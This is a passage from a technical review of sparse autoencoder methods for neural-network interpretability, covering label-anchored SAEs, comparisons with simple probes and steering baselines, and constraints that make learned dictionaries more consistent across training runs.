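To test whether the latents can control the model, Yang and colleagues add one latent's decoder column to the activation while the model answers a question about something else. For example, they add the university column while the model answers a question about a person's birth date, and count the swap as a success if the model names that person's university. The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the detailed results give 84.7%. The lower figure agrees with the paper's count of 154 failures, if each strength was tested on 1,000 examples as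 described.

They also removed the new losses one at a time, reporting each version at the steering strength that suited it best.

| Training | Right latent, held-out wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No alignment loss | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No orthogonality loss | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No value loss | 17.2% | 72.0% |

In the last row, accuracy fell to chance when only the value loss was missing, even though the alignment loss directly trains what the middle column measures. This makes it hard to say what each term contributes. The value loss is meant to make each anchored latent carry the attribute's actual value, but it achieved little of this. It ended at about 3.4 in one reported run, equivalent to giving the correct first token a typical probability of 3%.

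Yang and colleagues compare AlignSAE with a standard SAE only on the labelled attributes. They report that a standard SAE spreads each attribute over hundreds or thousands of latents, while AlignSAE uses about one. However, for AlignSAE their measure counts only the anchored latents, so its score could never exceed six. They acknowledge that the supervision produces the one-to-one match, which may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information.

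The "independence score" is the sum of squared covariances between pairs of free latents. It was 4.8 with the reconstruction-only stage and 157.8 without it. Both SAEs were trained on labels, so the comparison is about the training schedule, not the effect of anchoring. The free latents' average activation was also 13 times larger without the reconstruction-only stage. Scaling every activation up 13 times would raise the score by far more than the observed factor of 33, even if the correlations stayed the same.

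Yang and colleagues state that they did not train on the independence score, but their reported total losses add up only if the score is included with a weight of 0.01. If training did include it, a low score would be partly a result of minimising it directly.

The orthogonality loss could even make the free latents worse. Suppose 10% of inputs contain a dog and 1% contain a border collie, and the collie latent is anchored. A correct dog latent fires on every collie, so its covariance with the collie latent is 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.009. An absorbed dog latent doesn't fire on collies, so its covariance is 0 − 0.09 × 0.01 = −0.0009. The loss squares these covariances, so the correct latent's penalty is 100 times as large. The loss is based on the assumption that true features vary independently, and it pushes free latents away from any that don't.

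AlignSAE's labels still worked with more concepts. With 91 relations from the knowledge base FB15K, the strongest anchored latent was the correct one for 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of examples with new wordings or people, where chance is about 1%. Control was much harder in questions that chain two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The anchored latents identified both relations perfectly, but swaps succeeded only 7.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for a standard SAE. So a latent can identify a relation very accurately without giving much control over how the model uses it.

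### Concept-SAE

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, apply labels to image models. A vision-language model decides whether an image contains a concept, such as a beard, and a segmentation model marks where it is. Training then has three stages:

1. An encoder learns to predict each concept's presence and location from the network's activation.
2. With that encoder frozen, a decoder learns to rebuild the activation from these predictions alone.
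3. With both frozen, 36 free units learn to rebuild what is left, under an L1 penalty.

If $h$ is the activation, $\hat h_{\text{concept}}$ the output of the second stage and $z_{\text{free}}$ the values of the free units, the last stage minimises

$$\bigl\|\,\hat h_{\text{free}} + \hat h_{\text{concept}} - h\,\bigr\|^2 + \|z_{\text{free}}\|_1.$$

(The decoders are small multilayer networks, so a unit doesn't have a single decoder direction as a latent in an ordinary SAE does.)

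This is a direct version of the mechanism by which anchors might help free latents, since the labelled concepts explain their share of the activation before the free units begin. But freezing the concept decoder can also pass its mistakes on. A simplified case with one ordinary latent shows how. Let the latent fire at exactly 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise, and fit its decoder column $c$ and a constant $b$ by minimising the squared error. The best constant is the mean activation without the concept, and the constant plus the column must equal the mean with it. The column is therefore

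$$c = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}.$$

This is the difference in means, so a column fitted alone has the same faults as a centred class mean. In the earlier example with cages in 40% of parrot photographs, the column is roughly the parrot feature plus 0.4 of the cage feature. The free latents then have to subtract 0.4 of the cage feature when a parrot has no cage and add 0.6 when it has one. Ordinary non-negative latents would need both a cage latent and a "minus cage" latent to do this, and the second is not a feature. If the columns trained together, the parrot column could move to the true parrot feature and a single cage latent would be enough. Concept-SAE's training order doesn't allow this correction, though its location masks may reduce the problem for objects in different parts of an image.

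Ding and colleagues tested Concept-SAE with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Most of their evidence concerns the labelled concepts. On CelebA, where the labels describe faces, the reconstruction error in the background was 1.40 to 1.47 times the error in the face in three ResNet layers. The ratio was about 1.0 for a concept embedding model, an earlier method that represents each concept by learned vectors. The concept part of Concept-SAE therefore captured faces better than backgrounds, as intended.

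The concept scores also detected images altered to fool the classifier. On CelebA's vision transformer, the area under the ROC curve was 0.974, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random altered image above a random unaltered one (chance is 0.5). Ding and colleagues also corrected misclassified portraits by raising the scores for beards and Adam's apples in men and lowering them in women. This shows that the scores affect the prediction, but they had to know the right answer to choose the edit.

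For the free units, the paper shows four examples with eight images each and concludes that supervision doesn't reduce the units' capacity to find other concepts. The examples come from a manual search, and none of the paper's tables includes a standard SAE. The examples show that some free units are interpretable, but a standard SAE might have had more such units or fewer.

### Labelling everything

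In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) removed all the free latents. They wrote about 1,500 image prompts from a list of concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes and sitting in a car, then recorded the embedding that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes for each prompt. Since they knew which concepts each prompt contained, they fixed in advance which latents would be active and trained only those latents' values and the decoder. The method needs no encoder or sparsity penalty.

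Each concept has a block of ten latents, whose values are the same in every prompt that contains the concept. The block therefore always adds the same vector $v_k$, and the reconstruction of prompt $i$ is

$$\hat x_i = \sum_{k \in S_i} v_k,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of concepts in the prompt. A single latent per concept could express exactly the same reconstructions. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks might separate concepts more finely, but in this version a larger block can only change how training proceeds, not what the model can represent.

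The formula is a linear regression of embeddings on labels, so the concept vectors are unique if no concept's pattern of presence across the prompts is a weighted sum of the others' patterns. Even when every concept has a label, a carefully designed set of prompts can fail to meet this condition. For example, if every prompt names exactly one hair colour and exactly one setting, adding any vector $a$ to all the hair vectors and subtracting it from all the setting vectors leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Swapping brown hair for blond is unaffected because $a$ cancels out, but removing blond hair also removes $a$, which could be anything.

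In the main experiment, El Harzli and colleagues swapped the hair colour in prompts to produce combinations of hair, eyes and setting that had never appeared in training, then inspected more than 50 of the resulting images by eye. The hair colour changed correctly in all of them, although other parts of the image sometimes changed too. They say the task may be easy, and they did not compare their method with another editing method. They also point out that the model cannot discover a concept missing from its list, so this experiment can't show whether labels improve free latents.

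### Two related methods

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses labels only after the SAE has finished training. The SAE learns without supervision from the activations of an image generator. Its encoder is then frozen, and a linear map learns which latents to use for changing an attribute such as smiling. The labels therefore can't improve the latents, but they can be used to measure how well the latents match the attributes. Using the single best latent, a classifier recognised five facial attributes with 66% to 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With 16 latents, accuracy rose to between 82% and 99%, so ordinary training had evidently spread each attribute over several latents. Changing only the top latent still gave the most precise edits. For smiling, it changed the target attribute 4.5 times as much as other attributes on average, compared with 3.4 times for the best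 competing method.

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose a direction first and then train the network to use it. An SAE, by contrast, has to find directions in an existing network, so a direction anchor can be wrong. Their network compresses colours into four or five numbers and reconstructs the colours from those numbers. One penalty pulls examples labelled "red" toward the first axis, and another keeps different colours apart. About 83 labels among 96,064 training samples (0.09%) were enough.

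Removing the red component from an activation then raised the error on pure red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other listed colours intact. Permanently deleting the weights for the red axis also destroyed cyan, red's opposite on the colour wheel, because the network was using the same axis for that unlabelled colour. With an added penalty that kept other colours off the axis, deletion affected only red. Two opposite concepts can't share an SAE latent in this way, because latents can't be negative, but the result is still a warning that anchoring a concept doesn't reserve its direction for that concept. Fraser and Wielopolski selected each displayed model from 60 training runs. They measured whether the unlabelled colours survived the edits, not whether each had its own place in the representation.

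### If the concept is known, why train an SAE?

Computing a difference in means takes a few labelled examples and no training. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this method and other simple ones with SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of SAE latents, and had another language model write texts containing each concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

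The detection scores below are areas under the ROC curve. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
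| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three detection scores do not differ significantly. Using labels to choose the SAE latent raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917 without retraining. The published descriptions therefore caused much of the SAE's poor performance. A label-anchored latent would need to gain only 0.025 to match the difference in means, so better detection is a weak reason for anchoring. The benchmark may also be too easy to distinguish good methods from one another, since a classifier that only counts words scores within 0.03 of the best.

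These results fit the earlier synthetic test, in which supervised probes beat every SAE. They also show that the linear probe is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. The French example suggests a reason. The row (1, −0.75) measures French correctly, but adding it to an activation raises French by 1.56 and lowers legal language by 0.94. Reading a concept and writing it can require different directions. An SAE latent has an advantage over a single direction because it has one for reading and one for writing, but a researcher can also get both by training a probe for reading and computing a difference in means for writing.

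In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched latents from Gemma-2-9B SAEs with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, and that showed some sign of being able to affect the output. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but remained below prompting. The output check made only a modest difference, so latents that detected a tag well usually influenced the text as expected too.

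This is good evidence that some unsupervised latents represent recognisable concepts. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so the choice of concepts depended partly on what the SAE represented well. Someone who needs to detect a particular concept can't substitute one that the SAE represents better. The objection to training an SAE for a known concept therefore still applies.

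Supervision can also cover a whole dictionary rather than single concepts. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compute a supervised dictionary for indirect object identification, where a language model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. This task is narrow enough that a researcher can list the relevant attributes and decompose the activations without an SAE. The paper uses this dictionary as a standard for judging SAEs, testing whether a reconstruction preserves what the model needs for the task, whether editing a few features controls the answer, and whether the features' descriptions match their causal roles. In SAEs trained on the task, Makelov et al. also observed occlusion, where a stronger feature hides a weaker one, and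 oversplitting, where one feature splits into many.

### What the rest of the dictionary might add

The best reply to the objection is that an anchored latent belongs to a decomposition of the whole activation. A probe for legal language gives one number per text, while an SAE with an anchored legal latent also represents what else is in the text, including things nobody thought to label. Wu and colleagues note that supervised dictionaries need concepts known in advance, and suggest that such dictionaries and SAEs could complement each other.

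This reply assumes that anchoring makes the unlabelled part more useful than it would be in an ordinary SAE. Most of the support comes from Tang and colleagues' work on direction anchors, where the main synthetic comparison suggests roughly one extra recovered feature per anchor. For label anchors, the closest thing to evidence is the four free units in Concept-SAE, which were not compared with a baseline.

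An anchored SAE also has to outperform a simpler method, in which a researcher computes directions for the known concepts, subtracts their contributions from the activations and trains an ordinary SAE on the remainder. Concept-SAE's last stage is similar. If the simpler method revealed the unlabelled features equally well, tying latents to labels within the SAE would be more convenient but would provide no new information.

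AlignSAE's biographies could be used to test, with little compute, whether labelling some attributes helps a free latent learn an unlabelled one. One could label five of the six attributes, train as before but leave questions about the sixth out of the alignment and value losses, and then check whether a single free latent detects the sixth. Comparing the result with an SAE of the same size, trained for equally long without labels, would show whether the labels help, provided the experiment is repeated for each attribute with several random seeds. Running it without the orthogonality loss would show whether that term harms the free latents. The task studied by Makelov, Lange and Nanda would suit a harder version, because several known attributes are present in the same sentence and a free latent would have to separate them.

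## Can training be constrained without knowing any feature in advance?

Training can be constrained without any known features by limiting how often latents fire, which decoder directions are allowed, or how the encoder works. Some of these constraints come with proofs of recovery or uniqueness, which anchoring lacks, but the proofs rely on simplified data or training. On real networks, researchers have mostly tested whether separate training runs agree, but runs can agree on a wrong dictionary.

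### Measuring agreement between runs

If the training objective had a single best solution and training always found it, two runs that differed only in their random seed would learn the same dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a score for this. They pair each decoder column $a_i$ of one SAE with a different column of the other, choose the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and take the average:

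$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|}.$$

A score of 1 means the dictionaries match apart from order, scale and sign. The same comparison between a trained dictionary and the true one measures recovery.

Song and colleagues first tested synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features per input. A TopK SAE with 16 latents and the correct budget scored about 0.97 on both agreement and recovery. An SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63 on recovery, barely above the roughly 0.6 that 16 random directions would score in so small a space.

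On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an agreement of about 0.80, whereas random directions would score about 0.15. This is a best case, since Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Common latents were more reproducible than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 in the most active group and 0.51 in the least active.

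Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, were more pessimistic. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

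The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.40, the average would be 0.80, but at most 70% of the features would count as shared. Paulo and Belrose also used twice as many latents on Pythia and studied a different part of the network. They found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features.

The studies conflict over which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK above ReLU with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose find the reverse. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also find L1 more consistent. They call a latent unstable if a similar one appears in at most 5% of other runs. On GPT-2, with just over 60 active latents per input, 0.3% of latents were unstable with the L1 penalty and 9.8% with TopK. However, the L1 SAE's reconstructions explained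 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Scoring may explain part of the conflict, because Song and colleagues average over all latents, including the many in their L1 SAE that rarely fired.

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still learn mostly different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, but only 2% of features matched under a strict test, compared with 29% at 50 million activations.

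### Agreement does not prove truth

In the earlier border collie example, an L1 penalty favours a latent along $p+c$, the sum of the dog and collie directions, over one along the true collie direction $c$. If every run found that optimum, the agreement score would be 1 even though every run had learned the same wrong direction.

Some methods also produce agreement directly. Song and colleagues describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs together with an added loss term that pushes them to match. A high agreement score then shows mainly that the added term worked. The same applies to anchored latents, which agree across runs whether or not their anchors are right.

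Disagreement between runs does not prove poor recovery either. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. They explain that several learned directions could match one feature about equally well, so different runs settled on different ones. With only 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60.

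Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to study what differs between runs. An unstable latent from one run rarely reappeared in another, but each run's unstable latents together spanned much the same subspace. The rotated dictionary from earlier sections behaves the same way, since each rotation gives different latents that cover the same plane.

The same effect appeared in an experiment with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. More training doesn't seem to remove the problem in GPT-2, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

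Agreement is still useful evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability therefore reflected something the network had learned, which the description scores alone would not have shown.

### What the wrong L0 does

The simplest general constraint is a limit on how many latents may fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn against setting it incorrectly in the title of their paper *Sparse but Wrong: Incorrect L0 Leads to Incorrect Features in Sparse Autoencoders*. Earlier sections showed that too high a limit lets an SAE reconstruct well with rotated features. Too low a limit also causes errors.

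Suppose an SAE has two latents, only one may fire, and the true features are $e_1$ and $e_2$. On 20% of inputs both features appear at strength 1, and on the rest only one does, each equally often. The true dictionary has to drop a feature whenever both appear, so its average squared error is 0.20. Now keep one latent on $e_1$ and turn the other from $e_2$ toward $e_1$ by an angle $\varphi$, so that it also serves the inputs with both features. The average error becomes

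$$0.4\sin^2\varphi + 0.2\,(1-\sin 2\varphi),$$

which is lowest at $\varphi=22.5°$, where it is 0.117. The second latent then has a similarity of 0.92 with $e_2$. If the features appeared together on half of the inputs, the best angle would be 38° and the similarity 0.79. A third latent along $e_1+e_2$ would remove the error entirely, yet it would match neither feature.

In synthetic tests, Song and colleagues found that budgets that were too large or too small lowered both feature recovery and agreement between SAEs. They therefore suggest training several SAEs at each budget and choosing the budget with the highest agreement. This method requires no knowledge of the features. Reconstruction error can't be used to choose the budget because it keeps falling as the budget grows.

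It is less clear that agreement peaks at the right budget in a language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the TopK budget from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the unstable share rose steadily from 5.3% to 11.8%, so agreement was best at the smallest budget they tested. That budget could be near the right value, or runs with even smaller budgets could agree by learning the same mixtures.

### Controlling how often each latent fires

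A single budget for the whole SAE doesn't control individual latents. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group Bias Adaptation, which controls each latent through its bias, a constant added to the latent's input before the activation function. A more negative bias makes the latent fire less often.

The method splits the latents into groups with different target frequencies. By default there are ten groups, with targets from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm lowers the bias of any latent that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of any that almost never fires. Ordinary gradient training updates the other weights. The algorithm doesn't adjust the bias of a latent that fires less often than its target but is not nearly dead, so the target acts more like an upper limit.

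A ceiling on how often a latent fires can discourage mixtures, because a latent that responds to two features fires more often than either feature appears. But a mixture of two features that each appear on 1% of inputs fires on only about 2%, so the ceiling for the 10% group would not prevent it.

Chen and colleagues prove two results about recovery. The first says that the features are identifiable, apart from order, scale and the splitting of one feature into several, under conditions that include:

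- each input contains only a few features;
- the features are nearly perpendicular;
- for any two features, the share of one's inputs that also contain the other is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

For 1,000 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 3%. Tang and colleagues' default benchmark is below that, at 1%, although with ten features per input it only loosely meets the first condition. Hierarchical features fail the third condition completely, because every border collie is also a dog.

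The second result is that training finds every feature with high probability after a fixed number of steps. The proof covers a simplified algorithm with one group of latents, a fixed bias and a smooth activation function. It assumes that the features are random Gaussian vectors and that the SAE's output is too small for the latents to affect one another's training. It also requires at least roughly $n^{1.5}$ latents for $n$ features, or about 32,000 for 1,000 features, and more if each input mixes several features. Chen and colleagues found that far fewer latents were enough in simulations where the latents did affect one another's training. Anchored latents might help free ones through this same interaction, which the proof leaves out.

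Simulations support the limit on co-occurrence. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, the one-group method's recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

Chen and colleagues tested the full method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, using SAEs with about 66,000 latents. The method reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and its results changed little with the number of groups or the targets, provided there were at least about ten groups and the highest target was high enough. Across three seeds it was more consistent than TopK, but the L1 penalty was more consistent still in three of four comparisons. These comparisons cover only the latents with the strongest or most distinctive activations, the top 0.3% or 0.05% (about 200 or 33 per SAE), so they give little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

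### Redesigning the SAE

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* identifies three properties of ordinary SAEs that obstruct identifiability and changes each of them.

1. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE may need two opposite latents for one direction. The redesign keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values and allows negative ones, a rule called AbsTopK.
2. Decoder columns that fire together may overlap so much that several combinations of latents give nearly the same output. A penalty reduces the overlap.
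3. An encoder with one matrix may be too simple to find the right latents even with a good decoder. The redesign replaces it with a five-step encoder that revises its choice of latents at each step.

The second change relies on how well the decoder preserves lengths. For two unit-length columns with an inner product of $\mu$, the penalty is $\mu^2$. In the earlier toy example, the true directions for French and legal language have an inner product of 0.6, so the correct decoder incurs a penalty of 0.36 when both latents are among the strongest. Like AlignSAE's orthogonality loss, this term can push an SAE away from true features, in this case when they overlap.

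The guarantee is the near-uniqueness result described earlier, which compares two SAEs. If both meet its conditions on length and variety, the differences between their dictionaries and between their latent values shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. A formal check in the proof language Lean showed that one of the original assumptions was too weak, and the revised paper replaces it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution, and the paper states that recovery of the true features isn't guaranteed either.

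The experiments add the three changes one at a time. In the table, dictionary agreement is the average similarity of matched decoder columns from different runs. Code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Synthetic: dictionary agreement | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary agreement | Pythia-160M: code overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error |
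|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| The same with five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full redesign is almost perfectly consistent across runs. But this test puts TopK at a disadvantage because the synthetic feature strengths can be negative. Without negative latents, TopK would need two latents for every feature, and there are only 4,096 latents for 4,096 features. The scores also measure consistency between runs rather than agreement with the known true dictionary.

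On Pythia-160M, allowing negative latents accounts for all of the improvement. With 40 active latents per input, an overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs agree on about 23 of them, and 0.631 means about 31. The overlap penalty reduces agreement, and the five-step encoder brings it below the TopK level while giving the best reconstruction. But on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the penalty raised code overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the remaining instability mainly to optimisation.

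Allowing negative latents also has a drawback if feature strengths are never negative, as Tang and colleagues assume. To reconstruct inputs made of two such features, the rotated dictionary needs three ReLU latents, one along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and one in each direction along $(0.71,-0.71)$, but only two signed latents. Signed latents can make runs more consistent and still discard the information that feature strengths are never negative.

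### Changing the loss or restricting the decoder

Cui and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem for very rare features appeared earlier, also propose a remedy for features that are more common. They multiply the error in each coordinate of the activation by a weight $\gamma_i$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Gamma(x-\hat x)\|^2,\qquad \Gamma=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots).$$

Coordinates that seem to represent one concept get larger weights than those that mix several. Nobody knows which coordinates represent one concept in a real network, so Cui and colleagues use each coordinate's variance as a proxy. With their usual setting, doubling the variance doubles $\gamma_i$, which quadruples the weight on the squared error.

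The argument for this choice compares the SAE's loss with the error in the true feature strengths. The two differ by a term that depends on interference between features, and smaller weights on the mixed coordinates can reduce that term. But the comparison assumes that the SAE already has the true directions, so it doesn't prove that weighted training would find them.

Reweighting can't remove the basic degeneracy either. If a wrong dictionary reconstructs every input exactly, then $x-\hat x$ is zero and so is the loss under any weights. The weights matter only when reconstruction is imperfect, which it always is in practice.

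In a synthetic test with 20-dimensional activations, the weighted SAE estimated the true strengths better than an ordinary one when the features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, a language model predicted from a latent's description whether new texts would activate it. The weighted loss raised average accuracy across 12 layers by 3.8 percentage points. In a ResNet-18 image model, the images that most strongly activated a latent came from the same class more often with the weighted loss. These results suggest that the latents are easier to describe, but Cui and colleagues did not check whether different runs learned the same latents.

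Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict the decoder instead. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes the method as requiring each decoder column to lie in the convex hull of the data, so that each column is a weighted average of real activations with no negative weights. Fel and colleagues found that this made dictionaries more similar across runs. Song and colleagues caution that such constraints may make the SAE less able to represent the data.

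In the two-feature example, if strengths are never negative, every activation lies between $e_1$ and $e_2$, and so does every average of activations. The restriction therefore excludes the rotated dictionary, which needs $v=(0.71,-0.71)$, a direction outside this region. It still allows the mixed direction $u=(0.71, 0.71)$.

The same rule can exclude a true feature. In the border collie example, every activation that contains the collie direction $c$ contains at least as much of the dog direction $p$. A weighted average of activations therefore cannot point along $c$ alone, but it can point along the absorbed direction $p+c$. The constraint would make runs more consistent here by excluding the correct direction, $c$.

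### How these methods compare with anchoring

| Method | What must be known beforehand | What the theory guarantees | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature anchoring | Directions of some features | Nothing general about the free latents | Recovery on synthetic data; similarity to class means on CLIP |
| Redesigned SAE | No features, but a suitable budget | Near-agreement between two SAEs that both meet the conditions | Agreement on synthetic data, Pythia-160M and DINOv2 |
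| Group Bias Adaptation | A rough range of feature frequencies | Recovery by a simplified one-group version, if features rarely co-occur | Recovery on synthetic data (one group); reconstruction and agreement on Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Reweighted loss | A stand-in for how mixed each coordinate is | No recovery guarantee for weighted training | Error in true strengths on synthetic data; interpretability on Pythia-160M and ResNet-18 |
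| Archetypal SAE | A sample of activations | Decoder columns stay within the convex hull of the data | Agreement between runs on vision models |
| Budget chosen by agreement | No features, but several runs per budget | No recovery guarantee | Synthetic data and Pythia-160M |

No published experiment appears to compare any of these methods directly with anchoring or combine them with it. Several are older than anchoring. Tang and colleagues tested anchors only with standard SAE variants, and experiments with the general methods mostly use TopK or an L1 penalty as the baseline. The existing results also can't be ranked against one another, because agreement on Pythia and recovery on synthetic data are different measures.

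Anchoring should be easy to combine with these methods in most cases. Group Bias Adaptation uses the same vector for a latent's encoder row and decoder column, so one anchor would cover both. The labelled examples behind the anchor could also help choose the latent's frequency group. A class mean is a weighted average of activations, so before normalisation it satisfies the constraint in Archetypal SAEs. Neither combination would correct a class mean that mixes several features.

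Agreement between runs could also supply anchors without labels. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the decoder columns of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and initialize a new SAE with the columns that reappear most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one and had more stable latents. The same columns could serve as anchors, but any error that all the runs share, such as $p+c$ in place of $c$, would become an anchor too.

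Anchors from labelled data would be most useful where general constraints don't determine which features the SAE learns. The synthetic test with 20 features in one plane is an easy place to check this, because ordinary training already recovers the other 80. A researcher could anchor some of the 20 and measure whether the SAE recovers the rest of them, with and without each general constraint.
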